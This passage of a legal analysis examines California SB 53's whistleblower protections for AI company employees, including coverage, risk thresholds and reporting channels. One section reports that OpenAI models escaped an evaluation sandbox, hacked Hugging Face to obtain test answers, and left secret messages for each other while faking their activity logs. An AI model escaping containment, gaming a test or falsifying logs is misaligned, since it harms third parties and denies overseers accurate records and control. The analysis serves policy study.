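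On a narrow reading, the definition covers only the safety team, or only the members of it who work on catastrophic risks. The bill's history supports this reading. The legislature replaced a definition that covered nearly everyone with one that depends on safety duties, which it would have had little reason to do if most of the staff still qualified. Every employee has to follow some security rules, and if that were enough to qualify, the word "covered" would exclude almost nobody. The act also refers to "employees who are not covered employees", so the legislature evidently expected there to be some.

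A court will probably end up between these readings. LawAI thinks the language is broad enough that it probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety. This seems right for people whose assigned work includes preventing or studying one of the four incidents, even part-time. The instruction to construe the act liberally could lead a court to protect such people in a doubtful case. A court couldn't use it to cover the contractors whom the legislature deliberately removed, and probably couldn't use it to treat an ordinary software engineer as responsible for catastrophic risk.

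The act requires developers to notify only covered employees of their rights, although some law-firm summaries, such as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), say "all employees." A developer can comply by posting a notice in the workplace and giving new and remote covered employees an equivalent one, or by sending each covered employee a written notice every year and making sure they acknowledge it. An employee who has received a personal notice has good evidence that the company considers them covered. Not receiving one is much weaker evidence that an employee isn't covered, because the company may have defined coverage too narrowly.

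### What other employees keep and what they lack

Section 1107.1(j) (reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*) preserves section 1102.5 for everyone, including the right of employees outside the definition to report violations of SB 53. Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, calls the meaning of this provision unclear in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) and treats it as close to an admission that the chapter leaves out many potential whistleblowers. It does amount to such an admission, but its effect seems clear enough. LawAI adds that an employee who reports a violation of SB 53 under section 1102.5 can also ask for an injunction and benefits from a similar shift in the burden of proof.

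Employees not covered by SB 53 lack protection for reporting dangers that break no law, a right to a notice, and guaranteed access to the anonymous internal channel. SB 53's ban on contracts that stop employees from making reports protected by section 1102.5 also applies only to covered employees.

Luskin is more hopeful about the court-made doctrine against dismissals that violate public policy, which she thinks gives AI employees significant rights without SB 53's high thresholds. That may be true in a strong case, but the doctrine is unpredictable, and Gantt argues that people will not come forward unless the law assures them they won't be fired in the first place.

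### Five employees

The table applies the two readings to five people who might want to report a problem at a frontier developer.

| | Broad reading | Narrow reading | Section 1102.5, for suspected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer who guards model weights | Covered | Covered only if the job is closely tied to catastrophic risk | Applies |
| Pretraining researcher who sees alarming results | Covered if the job includes some duty to check for dangers | Not covered | Applies |
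| Contract red-teamer | Not covered, unless legally an employee | Not covered, unless legally an employee | Does not apply, unless legally an employee |
| Communications employee who sees a false safety claim | Probably not covered | Not covered | Applies |
| Safety researcher based outside California | Depends on place of work and contract | Depends on place of work and contract | Depends on place of work and contract |

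The security engineer benefits from the Labor Code's wider definition of an incident, because a theft of weights need not hurt anyone to count. A company whose weights are copied still has them, however, so a court would have to decide whether it has lost property. The act also excludes a fall in the value of equity. But the engineer's duties concern the risk of a theft, including one that leads to much worse harm, and a company would find it awkward to argue that guarding its most dangerous asset has nothing to do with critical safety incidents. An employee who manages office laptops has a much weaker claim to protection.

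A pretraining researcher works on the first and largest stage of a model's training, and the job is to make the model more capable. If an unfinished version gives expert answers about dangerous pathogens, the researcher may be the first person in the company to know, but noticing a danger does not make the researcher responsible for assessing it. The company's own documents could decide whether the researcher is covered. If its frontier AI framework or internal rules require all research staff to check for dangerous capabilities and escalate them, the researcher can argue that the company assigned the responsibility. The argument is also stronger if a manager asked the researcher to investigate. Otherwise, the researcher would have no protection under the chapter for raising a danger that breaks no law, but could pass the results to a covered colleague, who would be protected for reporting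 them.

A red-teamer attacks a model to find out what harm it can do, which is "assessing" risk, but a contractor who does this work falls outside the chapter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that removing contractors left "third parties, such as red-teamers or auditors" unprotected. The exception is a worker the company calls a contractor but the law treats as an employee. The employment lawyer Smith (2026) explains in a guide to section 1102.5 that such workers may qualify, and LawAI thinks contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue that they do.

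Arguing over whether a worker is an employee could be slow and expensive, however. *Bennett v. Rancho California Water District*, a summary by the defendant's lawyers, Horvitz & Levy, describes a 2019 case in which a worker sued a water district under section 1102.5. The appeal court overturned the judgment and ordered a new trial because the worker had not been made to prove in court that he was an employee. Since 2020, the Labor Code has treated most workers as employees unless the hiring company shows otherwise. This should help, but the rule has many exceptions.

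The communications employee loses the least by not being a covered employee. Suppose the company publishes a press release claiming it ran safety tests that it never ran. This would probably breach SB 53's ban on false statements, so the employee could report it under section 1102.5 without being covered. A vague boast about taking safety seriously would be much harder to report.

Protection may also depend on where an employee works. SB 53 does not expressly require a covered employee to work in California, and its notice rules mention remote staff. But Gantt reads the chapter as covering California-based employees, and LawAI understands the Labor Code to govern only employment contracts under California law.

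A 2024 federal appeal decision, *Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc.*, is the clearest warning that employees working abroad may not be protected. Tayo Daramola worked remotely from Montreal for Oracle's Canadian subsidiary, under a contract governed by Canadian law. He managed a software project for American universities and had supervisors in the United States. After he reported suspected fraud to Oracle and the SEC, the company removed him as project manager, and he eventually resigned. The trial court dismissed his claims under two federal laws and section 1102.5 because he worked in Canada. The Ninth Circuit affirmed, giving more weight to his residence, his employer and the law of his contract than to his American supervisors or his use of servers in California.

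A safety researcher in London, employed by a British subsidiary under English law, would face much the same problem. It is less clear where someone in Seattle or New York stands. Alexi's *Does California employment law apply to an employee who lives ...*, a legal research memo, describes one federal court that applied California law because the employer had made its policies there, and another that focused on where the employees worked. Both cases concerned wages rather than whistleblowing, so they offer limited guidance. An out-of-state employee with a California contract and a manager in San Francisco has a reasonable argument for protection, but would be unwise to rely on it without legal advice.

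### Former employees and outside evaluators

The definition does not mention former employees. Someone who is fired for reporting a danger while employed should be protected, since both the report and the retaliation happened during the job. Protection is less certain for a covered employee who makes a report, resigns, and only then suffers retaliation, such as an attempt to take back equity. A court could reasonably protect that person, because otherwise a company could wait until the employee left before retaliating. Someone who first reports a danger after leaving has the weakest claim, because the chapter protects "a covered employee", and that person no longer has a job or duties at the company.

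SB 53 forbids a developer to make a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. An employee who signs an exit agreement with such a term on the last day of work is still an employee at that moment, so the ban arguably applies even if the company tries to enforce the agreement years later. The act would have been clearer, and more useful to people in the position of OpenAI's departing staff in 2024, if it had explicitly included former employees.

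Section 1102.5(d), as published in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021), bars employers from retaliating against an employee for having used their rights under the section in a former job. A researcher who reported a violation at one AI company is therefore protected from retaliation for that report at the next. SB 53 adds no equivalent rule for reports of dangers that break no law.

Outside evaluators are organizations or individuals that test a developer's models independently. The transparency chapter requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. But the whistleblower chapter does not stop a developer from ending an evaluator's contract or refusing it access to the next model because the evaluator warned the government. LawAI observes that evaluators also have no protection for taking part in government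 investigations.

Section 1102.5 gives an evaluator's staff some protection, because it binds their employer too and its wording does not require that the employer committed the violation. A tester at a California evaluation firm who reports that a developer broke SB 53 can therefore argue that the firm may not punish them for it. This does little if the developer responds by ending its work with the firm. Members of the public, including evaluators, can also report critical safety incidents to OES, but the office does not have to review these reports, and the act does not protect the senders from retaliation.

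### Should the law protect only some employees?

The best argument for protecting only a limited class of employees is that their reports will be better informed. People who assess catastrophic risks for a living can tell alarming test results from routine ones, which LawAI counts as an advantage of the definition. A smaller class also gives fewer people legal protection for passing on sensitive information. According to LawAI's earlier analysis, if a law protected every disclosure, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its employees, and public warnings about a dangerous capability might help others reproduce it.

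SB 53 does not protect public disclosures by anyone, and its reasonable cause requirement excludes badly informed reports, regardless of who makes them. A pretraining researcher who has seen the test results may have better evidence than a safety team member who has only seen a summary.

The number of potential whistleblowers was probably never very large. *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's comment on an early draft of the bill with wider coverage, roughly estimated that only hundreds or low thousands of people might be in a position to report such risks. This suggests that protecting all of them would not have overwhelmed the companies or the state.

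The case against the limit is that employees who aren't assigned to look for dangers may still notice them. Unexpected dangers are likely to turn up in ordinary work, such as when a training run behaves strangely or a customer complaint reveals an unknown capability. LawAI earlier called it "inadvisable" to exclude contractors from an AI whistleblower law, because outside testers are well placed to find new risks, and praised a draft of SB 53 that covered contractors. A vague boundary also discourages covered employees from reporting. A security engineer who can't tell whether a judge would consider them covered may decide not to make a report that the law was meant to protect.

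On balance, the case against the limit is stronger. The legislature could have protected everyone at the company who had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger, while keeping the same short list of people who may receive the report.

### Could the protections do harm?

Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, made the most detailed argument that employees could misuse the protections. In *More on SB 53*, written shortly before the bill passed, he warned that it could become a "layoff shield". An employee who expected to lose their job could file a whistleblower claim and ask for an injunction, a court order that would block the dismissal. The employee would need to show only "reasonable cause", and the order would stay in force while the company appealed. Chilson thought this could delay a dismissal for months on very little evidence and pressure companies to settle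 weak claims.

He is right that the standard is low, but he overlooks part of what the employee must show when he suggests that vague terms such as "loss of control" would make it easy to meet. The court needs reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the section, which in a dismissal case means retaliation for a protected report. A frightening account of a model is not enough unless the employee also shows some link to the dismissal. The act also lets a company discipline or dismiss a covered employee for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim while a temporary injunction is in force.

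Chilson's objection is stronger for actual layoffs. The exception refers to an employee's "conduct", and a company that closes a whole team for financial reasons is not responding to anyone's conduct. A covered employee who hears that cuts are coming could make a report and later claim to have been laid off because of it. Judges would reject some of these claims, but the company would still have to spend time and money answering them. Chilson proposed requiring employees to make an initial showing of a link between the report and the dismissal, making them post a bond or pay costs for meritless claims, and allowing fast appeals. Fast appeals seem the least harmful of these, because they would correct mistakes without making honest employees risk money they may not have. He did not give an example of such abuse, although California already allowed employees in other industries to seek similar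 injunctions.

Chilson also called the anonymous reporting process a "goldmine" for lawsuits. Large frontier developers must regularly share reports and their responses with officers and directors, and shareholders or other plaintiffs could use this record to argue that the board knew of a danger and did nothing. He expected companies to respond with defensive paperwork instead of better safety. He wanted the law to protect the summaries from private plaintiffs and to send most reports to a board committee.

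Some companies will probably write these records with litigation in mind. However, directors who know a warning is on record also have a strong reason to deal with it, because a plaintiff can make little use of a record that shows the board investigated promptly and fixed the problem.

The definition of a covered employee could have another side effect, which Chilson does not discuss. Because coverage depends on duties that the company assigns, a company that wanted fewer protected employees could concentrate risk work in a small team, rewrite job descriptions, or limit who sees worrying test results. This would make the company less safe as well as less accountable, since fewer people could spot a mistake.

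The incentive exists but is probably weak for most companies. A large frontier developer needs many people to test models, secure weights and respond to incidents, and it must follow the framework in which it describes this work. Hiding results from other employees would also slow down research, and section 1102.5 would still protect anyone who found out about a violation. Rewriting job descriptions is easier, but a court may look at what an employee actually did. Companies already keep some information within small teams to prevent theft, so it would be hard to tell whether a company was also restricting information because it feared whistleblowers.

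Outsourcing is the more worrying possibility. LawAI notes that AI companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. A developer may have good reasons to outsource more of this work, including a wish for independent scrutiny, but when a job moves from an employee to a contractor, the whistleblower chapter no longer covers the person doing it.

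## Which dangers and violations can an employee report?

Section 1107.1(a) of the Labor Code protects a covered employee who reports either a danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the transparency chapter. The danger must be enormous, but it need not involve a broken law. A violation such as a missing web page can qualify even if it poses no danger.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

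The Labor Code's definition, which AGORA reproduces, requires a "foreseeable and material" risk arising from the way a frontier developer develops, stores, uses or deploys a foundation model. The model must also materially contribute to the harm. The definition covers more than released products, including models still in training and models whose weights are stored on a poorly secured server. But the danger must come from the developer's own activities, so an employee can't use this ground to report what they have learned about a rival.

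The definition seems to count deaths and serious injuries together towards its threshold of more than 50 people, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough. Lost equity value does not count towards the alternative threshold of more than $1 billion in property damage. If an attack destroyed $200 million of a bank's property and reduced its market value by $5 billion, only the $200 million would count.

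A report of property damage alone may not be protected. Section 1107.1 refers to a danger to "the public health or safety", and a theft of $2 billion from a bank might endanger neither. A court would probably hesitate to read the section in a way that makes the property threshold meaningless, but an employee who expects mainly financial losses would be wise to explain how people could also get hurt.

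All of this harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

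The list leaves out many dangers. For example, it would not cover a medical chatbot whose bad advice killed hundreds of patients, or a model that helped a government persecute its critics.

The definition also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A company could answer a warning about weapons by pointing to a published paper with the same instructions, but not by pointing to a rival's chatbot. A model that assembles scattered facts into a usable plan arguably produces something new, even if every fact was public. The definition likewise excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

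### Applying the thresholds

The casualty threshold for reporting a danger to the government is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. LawAI points out that a model that could help someone make a chemical weapon that would kill 49 people therefore appears to pose too small a danger to report, even if the company is doing nothing about it. In practice, a weapon that kills 49 people will usually injure others, and two serious injuries would bring the total to 51.

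The test also concerns how bad an incident could be, not its average toll. If a weapon has a 10% chance of killing 490 people and otherwise fails, the expected number of deaths is again 49 (0.1 × 490), but the risk is far above the threshold if a 10% chance is material. An employee should report both the worst outcome that the evidence supports and the most likely one.

The single-incident rule can exclude harm that totals far more than the threshold. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times. If 500 people die in 500 unconnected incidents, none of the incidents meets the threshold, and ten separate attacks that kill 50 people each fall just short. The chapter does not define what separates one incident from another. One release of a pathogen that killed 500 people over several months would surely be a single incident,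 but whether a week of similar attacks by copies of the same model would also count as one could be disputed.

LawAI concludes that the definition leaves out any cyberattack, murder or theft that a person directs a model to commit, however large the scale. If criminals could use a model to shut down hospitals and kill 300 patients, an employee who warned of this would probably have no protection on this ground. This gap is odd, since the definition covers helping a terrorist make a weapon but not helping the same terrorist attack a power grid. The boundary is unclear, though. Someone who gives a model a one-line goal and comes back two days later has directed the attack but hardly supervised it, so the employee could argue that there was no meaningful human oversight.

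The gap affects a fairly realistic case that Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagined in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. A company's tests show that a new model, after some jailbreaking, can plan and execute cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company releases the model with weak safeguards and publicly misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold used the example to argue for a federal bill that would protect warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken.

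SB 53 might not protect that warning as a report of danger. The financial damage is less than a tenth of the threshold, and a person would be directing the attacks. The employee would have to show that the loss of infrastructure could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people and that the model would act largely alone. The employee could probably report the company's false statements more easily, as a violation of the transparency chapter, if those statements concerned catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its own framework.

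A small chance of a huge loss is harder to judge. Suppose a team has evidence of a 1% chance that a model will escape control and cause an incident that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, and the risk is plainly foreseeable, but the chapter sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk. A court might dismiss 1% as remote if it takes "material" to refer only to likelihood, but 1% should be more than enough if severity also counts, which makes more sense in a law about catastrophes. The employee would probably find it harder to defend the estimate itself, because there is no long record of similar events to base it on.

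### What the employee must believe

A catastrophic risk must also create a "specific and substantial danger", which the chapter does not define. Bullock and Arnold, discussing nearly the same phrase in the federal bill, expected it to exclude reports about highly speculative future harms. "Specific" presumably means that the employee has to identify a particular model, plan or weakness and explain how it could lead to disaster. A researcher would very probably meet that standard by reporting that a particular model gives reliable weapons advice and that the company plans to release it with a filter that failed in testing. A general belief that advanced AI will probably end badly is not a specific danger.

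"Reasonable cause to believe" is an objective standard. The facts available to the employee must be ones that would lead a reasonable person in the same position to the same belief. This is stricter than the good faith that the internal channel requires, because a sincere belief is not enough. But the employee can be wrong and still be protected. If later tests show that the model was harmless, the chapter still covers the earlier report as long as the evidence supported it at the time.

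LawAI considers the standard friendly to whistleblowers. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a serious risk exists, not that a catastrophe will happen. However, LawAI worries that the high threshold for catastrophic risk will deter people, because the harm from a new AI system is difficult to estimate. A tester may be certain that something is wrong without knowing whether it could hurt 20 people or 2,000.

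### Violations of the transparency chapter

An employee who reports a violation can often avoid these estimates by comparing what the company did with what the statute or the company's own framework required. The violation might be a missing or incomplete framework or transparency report, a broken framework commitment, an unexplained change to the framework, a late incident report or a misleading statement about safety.

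Some duties are less visible to outsiders. A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year. It must also send OES summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. A developer that redacts a document required by the chapter must generally describe and justify the redaction. It must also keep the full version for five years, though only an insider is likely to know whether it has done so.

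The seriousness of a violation affects the fine but not the employee's protection, so employees don't have to guess which violations are serious enough to report. A company might reasonably complain that this lets them report trivial paperwork errors to the Attorney General, but that seems a minor drawback because trivial reports are easy to answer.

### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

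The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of such violations in February and September 2026. An OpenAI employee with the same concerns could have reported them under SB 53.

The February accusation concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, described it as the first launch OpenAI was treating as "High capability" in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main policy on severe risks. These safeguards are meant to catch, for example, a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research.

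OpenAI denied any violation, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the framework required the extra safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said proxy tests and its internal experts' judgment showed no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

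The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI's reading may be correct, but an employee who read the framework as Calvin did could still have had reasonable cause to believe the company had violated it. The act would protect that employee's report even if a court later sided with OpenAI. The company's explanation in its safety report would not necessarily defeat the claim, because a developer that changes its framework must publish the modified version and justify the change.

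In September the Midas Project alleged at least three violations by OpenAI. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to assess each new model and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

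OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so those assessments could not supply one.

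This accusation is stronger than the February one because it depends less on interpretation. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it assigned them privately, it had to publish a summary of any results that concerned catastrophic risks. OpenAI's best defense may be that it did equivalent work under different names, but that claim would be hard to defend for loss of control. An employee who took part in the assessments could tell the Attorney General which of these happened.

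### Critical safety incidents

The two chapters of SB 53 define "critical safety incident" differently, so a covered employee's job may concern an incident that the company has no duty to report.

| Kind of incident | Transparency chapter: what the company must report | Whistleblower chapter: used to define covered employees |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, or alteration or theft of, model weights | Only if death or bodily injury results | If death, bodily injury, or property damage or loss results |
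| A catastrophic risk that materializes | If harm results | If harm results |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | If it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same conditions |
| Models included | Frontier models, trained with more than 10^26 operations | All foundation models, whatever their size |

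Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and cause $50 million in property losses without hurting anyone. The engineer who guards the weights is probably a covered employee, but the company does not have to report the theft to OES, so its silence is not a violation. The engineer could report the danger only by showing that the theft created a catastrophic risk, for example because the thieves could use the model to make weapons.

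The whistleblower protections also refer to foundation models, a wider category than frontier models. A covered employee may therefore warn that one of the company's smaller models creates a catastrophic danger, even though the company's framework does not have to cover that model. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the exclusion of models below the computing threshold among the changes made to answer opponents' concerns. Courts will have to apply the text whether the legislature deliberately kept the wider term for whistleblowers or overlooked the Labor Code.

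"Property" may also mean different things in the two chapters. The transparency chapter defines it to include intangible property, such as data and software, but the whistleblower chapter doesn't define it. A court would probably read the word the same way in both, since they belong to the same act and it would be strange for a law about AI to exclude digital losses.

### The Hugging Face break-in

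In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, and they apparently attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its testing.

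Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged responsibility five days later. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI might have had no duty to report it to the state. Nobody had died or been physically injured, and the monetary harm was limited, so only the provision on deceptive models could apply.

They questioned whether the incident met each part of that provision. The models might have deceived OpenAI, or might simply have used every available means to complete the task. The break-in happened during an evaluation, but one that was not designed to produce an attack on a real company, so the exemption for tests arguably did not apply. The hardest question was whether the incident showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", since almost any improvement in a model's abilities could increase that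 risk to some degree.

Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the law's text than KQED's stronger claim that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The text excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and a test of hacking skill does not necessarily test whether a model will deceive its developer and escape.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, an independent investigation published later that month by METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found that the AI agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The logs are much better evidence of deception than anyone outside OpenAI had in July, so the case for a duty to report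 is stronger than Snow's answer suggested. Whether OpenAI had that duty is still uncertain, because it could argue that the incident showed no material increase in *catastrophic* risk.

An employee who told the Attorney General that OpenAI had missed the 15-day deadline would have needed only reasonable cause to believe it. Because specialists disagreed about so much, such a belief could have been reasonable even if it was wrong. The belief would be harder to defend after OES had publicly taken the opposite view, unless the employee knew about evidence, such as the faked logs, that OES might not have considered.

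A covered employee might also have warned that further tests posed a danger. SB 53 lists both an autonomous cyberattack and an escape from control as ways a catastrophe could happen, so only the scale of the harm would be in doubt. The employee would have needed evidence that another escape could hurt more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for instance because the models could reach hospitals or power companies and OpenAI had not fixed the weakness. A report that only described the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have been enough, because that attack caused much less harm. Evidence that OpenAI planned to repeat the test with a more capable model and similar controls would have made the danger more specific.

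OpenAI's own policies offered another possible basis for a report. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) reports that several safety specialists thought the models had reached the "critical" level in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, which also weakened OpenAI's February argument about long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading put the models at the critical level but acknowledged that the definition was vague about how severe the security flaws had to be. OpenAI did not say whether the models met the definition, and promised a technical report after a review.

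Employees also need to know which of a company's many safety documents the law makes binding. By July, OpenAI had identified the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law, and Nolan described the older Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. Breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework would violate SB 53 only if the newer framework incorporated that promise, or if OpenAI had made misleading statements about how it managed catastrophic risk.

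Section 1102.5 could also have protected a report that the break-in violated computer crime law. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would likely be a crime. Applying such a law to OpenAI would be harder because the company apparently did not intend its models to attack anyone.

### Attempts to widen the law

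After the break-in, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the act. Wiener defended the law as strong in July but later told Mission Local that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the break-in.

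On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had once opposed. The company wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for behavior that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers.

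Others suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said expensive monitoring could create a "moat" around established companies, though he thought the safeguards might also be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). His objection is weaker because SB 53 applies only to companies that train models above a very high computing threshold, and a company that can afford such training can probably afford to monitor it.

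OpenAI's proposal closely matched the incident that had just embarrassed the company, and it might not have covered a model that escaped its developer's control without entering anyone else's systems. Arnold and Llerena proposed that companies also report loss of control and model theft even when nobody was harmed, along with unexpected events that revealed dangerous capabilities or security failures. They also wanted regulators to have the power to investigate and to update the rules. They argued that the law should not require proof that an incident is serious before a company has to report it, because the state needs the report to find out whether it is.

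OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended. The session produced two AI auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes as a state-recognized framework for independent audits. The changes OpenAI requested evidently did not pass, since the state was still recommending wider incident reporting in November.

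In September, Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom had ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. At an October hearing on SB 53, Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills for the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). The state published its recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, mandatory baseline standards, independent testing and a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency.

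Newsom said he was "ready to go" on new legislation but needed the support of legislative leaders to call a special session before he left office. He had not announced a decision by 26 November, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026).

The legislature could also help whistleblowers by adding new duties for companies to the transparency chapter. Employees could then report breaches of those duties without any change to the Labor Code. But widening the definition of a critical safety incident in that chapter alone would not change who counts as a covered employee, because the Labor Code defines that term separately. To protect a covered employee who warns of a lawful danger that might kill 49 people, the legislature would have to amend the whistleblower chapter itself.

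## Who may receive a report, and can a contract forbid it?

The whistleblower chapter protects a covered employee's report only if it goes to one of four recipients. Section 1107.1(a) of the Labor Code, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces, lists them:

- the Attorney General
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

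Employees may choose any of these recipients and do not have to report internally first. A frontier developer may not use a contract to block such reports, but it can still forbid employees to take their warnings to the press.

### The four recipients

Luskin finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means the California or the US Attorney General. It almost certainly means California's, since other parts of the act give that office duties concerning employees' reports. The US Attorney General could receive reports under either reading, as a federal authority.

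The act does not define "federal authority". The term presumably covers any federal agency, so an employee worried about a biological weapon could go to the FBI without working out which office is responsible for AI. Finding an agency that can act on the report is harder because, as LawAI observes, no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI.

A "person with authority over" the employee includes the employee's manager and the executives above that manager. It probably also includes the board of directors acting together. Whether it includes a single director is less certain, because directors do not usually give orders to staff on their own.

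The fourth category of recipient is narrower than its equivalent in section 1102.5, which protects a report to any colleague with authority to investigate. Under SB 53, that colleague must also be a covered employee. LawAI sees an advantage in this, since it encourages people to approach the specialists best placed to assess a risk. But a company lawyer or human resources officer may have authority to investigate without being responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, so a report to them about a danger that breaks no law may not be protected. An employee who reports to such a person would be wise to send the same report to their own manager.

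### Telling people who already know

Employees at AI companies often raise problems that their managers already know about. Suppose a safety team briefs the executives on an alarming test result, the executives decide to release the model anyway, and a tester objects in writing. The tester has told them nothing new, so the company might argue that the tester did not "disclose" any information.

The California Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument under section 1102.5 in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (Liu, 2023). In 2014, a bartender complained to the owner of a nightclub that he had not paid her for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. An appeal court had held that her complaint was not a disclosure, because the owner obviously knew whether he had paid her.

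The Supreme Court disagreed. It pointed out that the law often uses "disclose" for information the recipient may already have, as when a landlord must disclose mold that the tenant can see. Section 1102.5 also protects reports to colleagues who can fix a problem, whether or not they already know about it. The court drew on the reasoning in an earlier decision that if the law protected only the first person to report a violation, others would keep quiet for fear that someone had already reported it.

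The ruling concerns section 1102.5, but SB 53 uses nearly the same words to protect employees for "disclosing" information, and the legislature chose them two years after the decision. A court would very probably read SB 53 the same way. That reading would protect the tester who objects to the release, a second employee who reports the same danger, and someone who gives the Attorney General information about an incident the office is already investigating.

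### The hotline

Covered employees may report to a whistleblower hotline that section 1102.7 requires the Attorney General to run. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7*, the hotline takes calls about possible violations of state or federal law and about companies that breach their fiduciary duties to shareholders, investors or employees. The California Department of Industrial Relations gives the number, 1-800-952-5225, in its notice of whistleblowers' rights. Under SB 53, covered employees may also call about catastrophic dangers, even if the company has broken no law.

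The Attorney General must refer each call to "the appropriate government authority" for review and possible investigation. That authority is much harder to identify when the call concerns a lawful but dangerous AI model than when an employer has dumped chemicals in a river.

Section 1102.7 requires officials to keep information from a hotline call confidential during the initial review, including the names of the caller and the employer. LawAI's criticism that the outside channels have no anonymity or confidentiality requirements is therefore slightly overstated. However, the section does not define the initial review or require confidentiality afterwards, and it refers only to calls, so it may not cover a letter or an email. A caller can refuse to give a name, but the company may still be able to identify them if, for example, only six people saw the test result they reported.

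### Recipients whom the act leaves out

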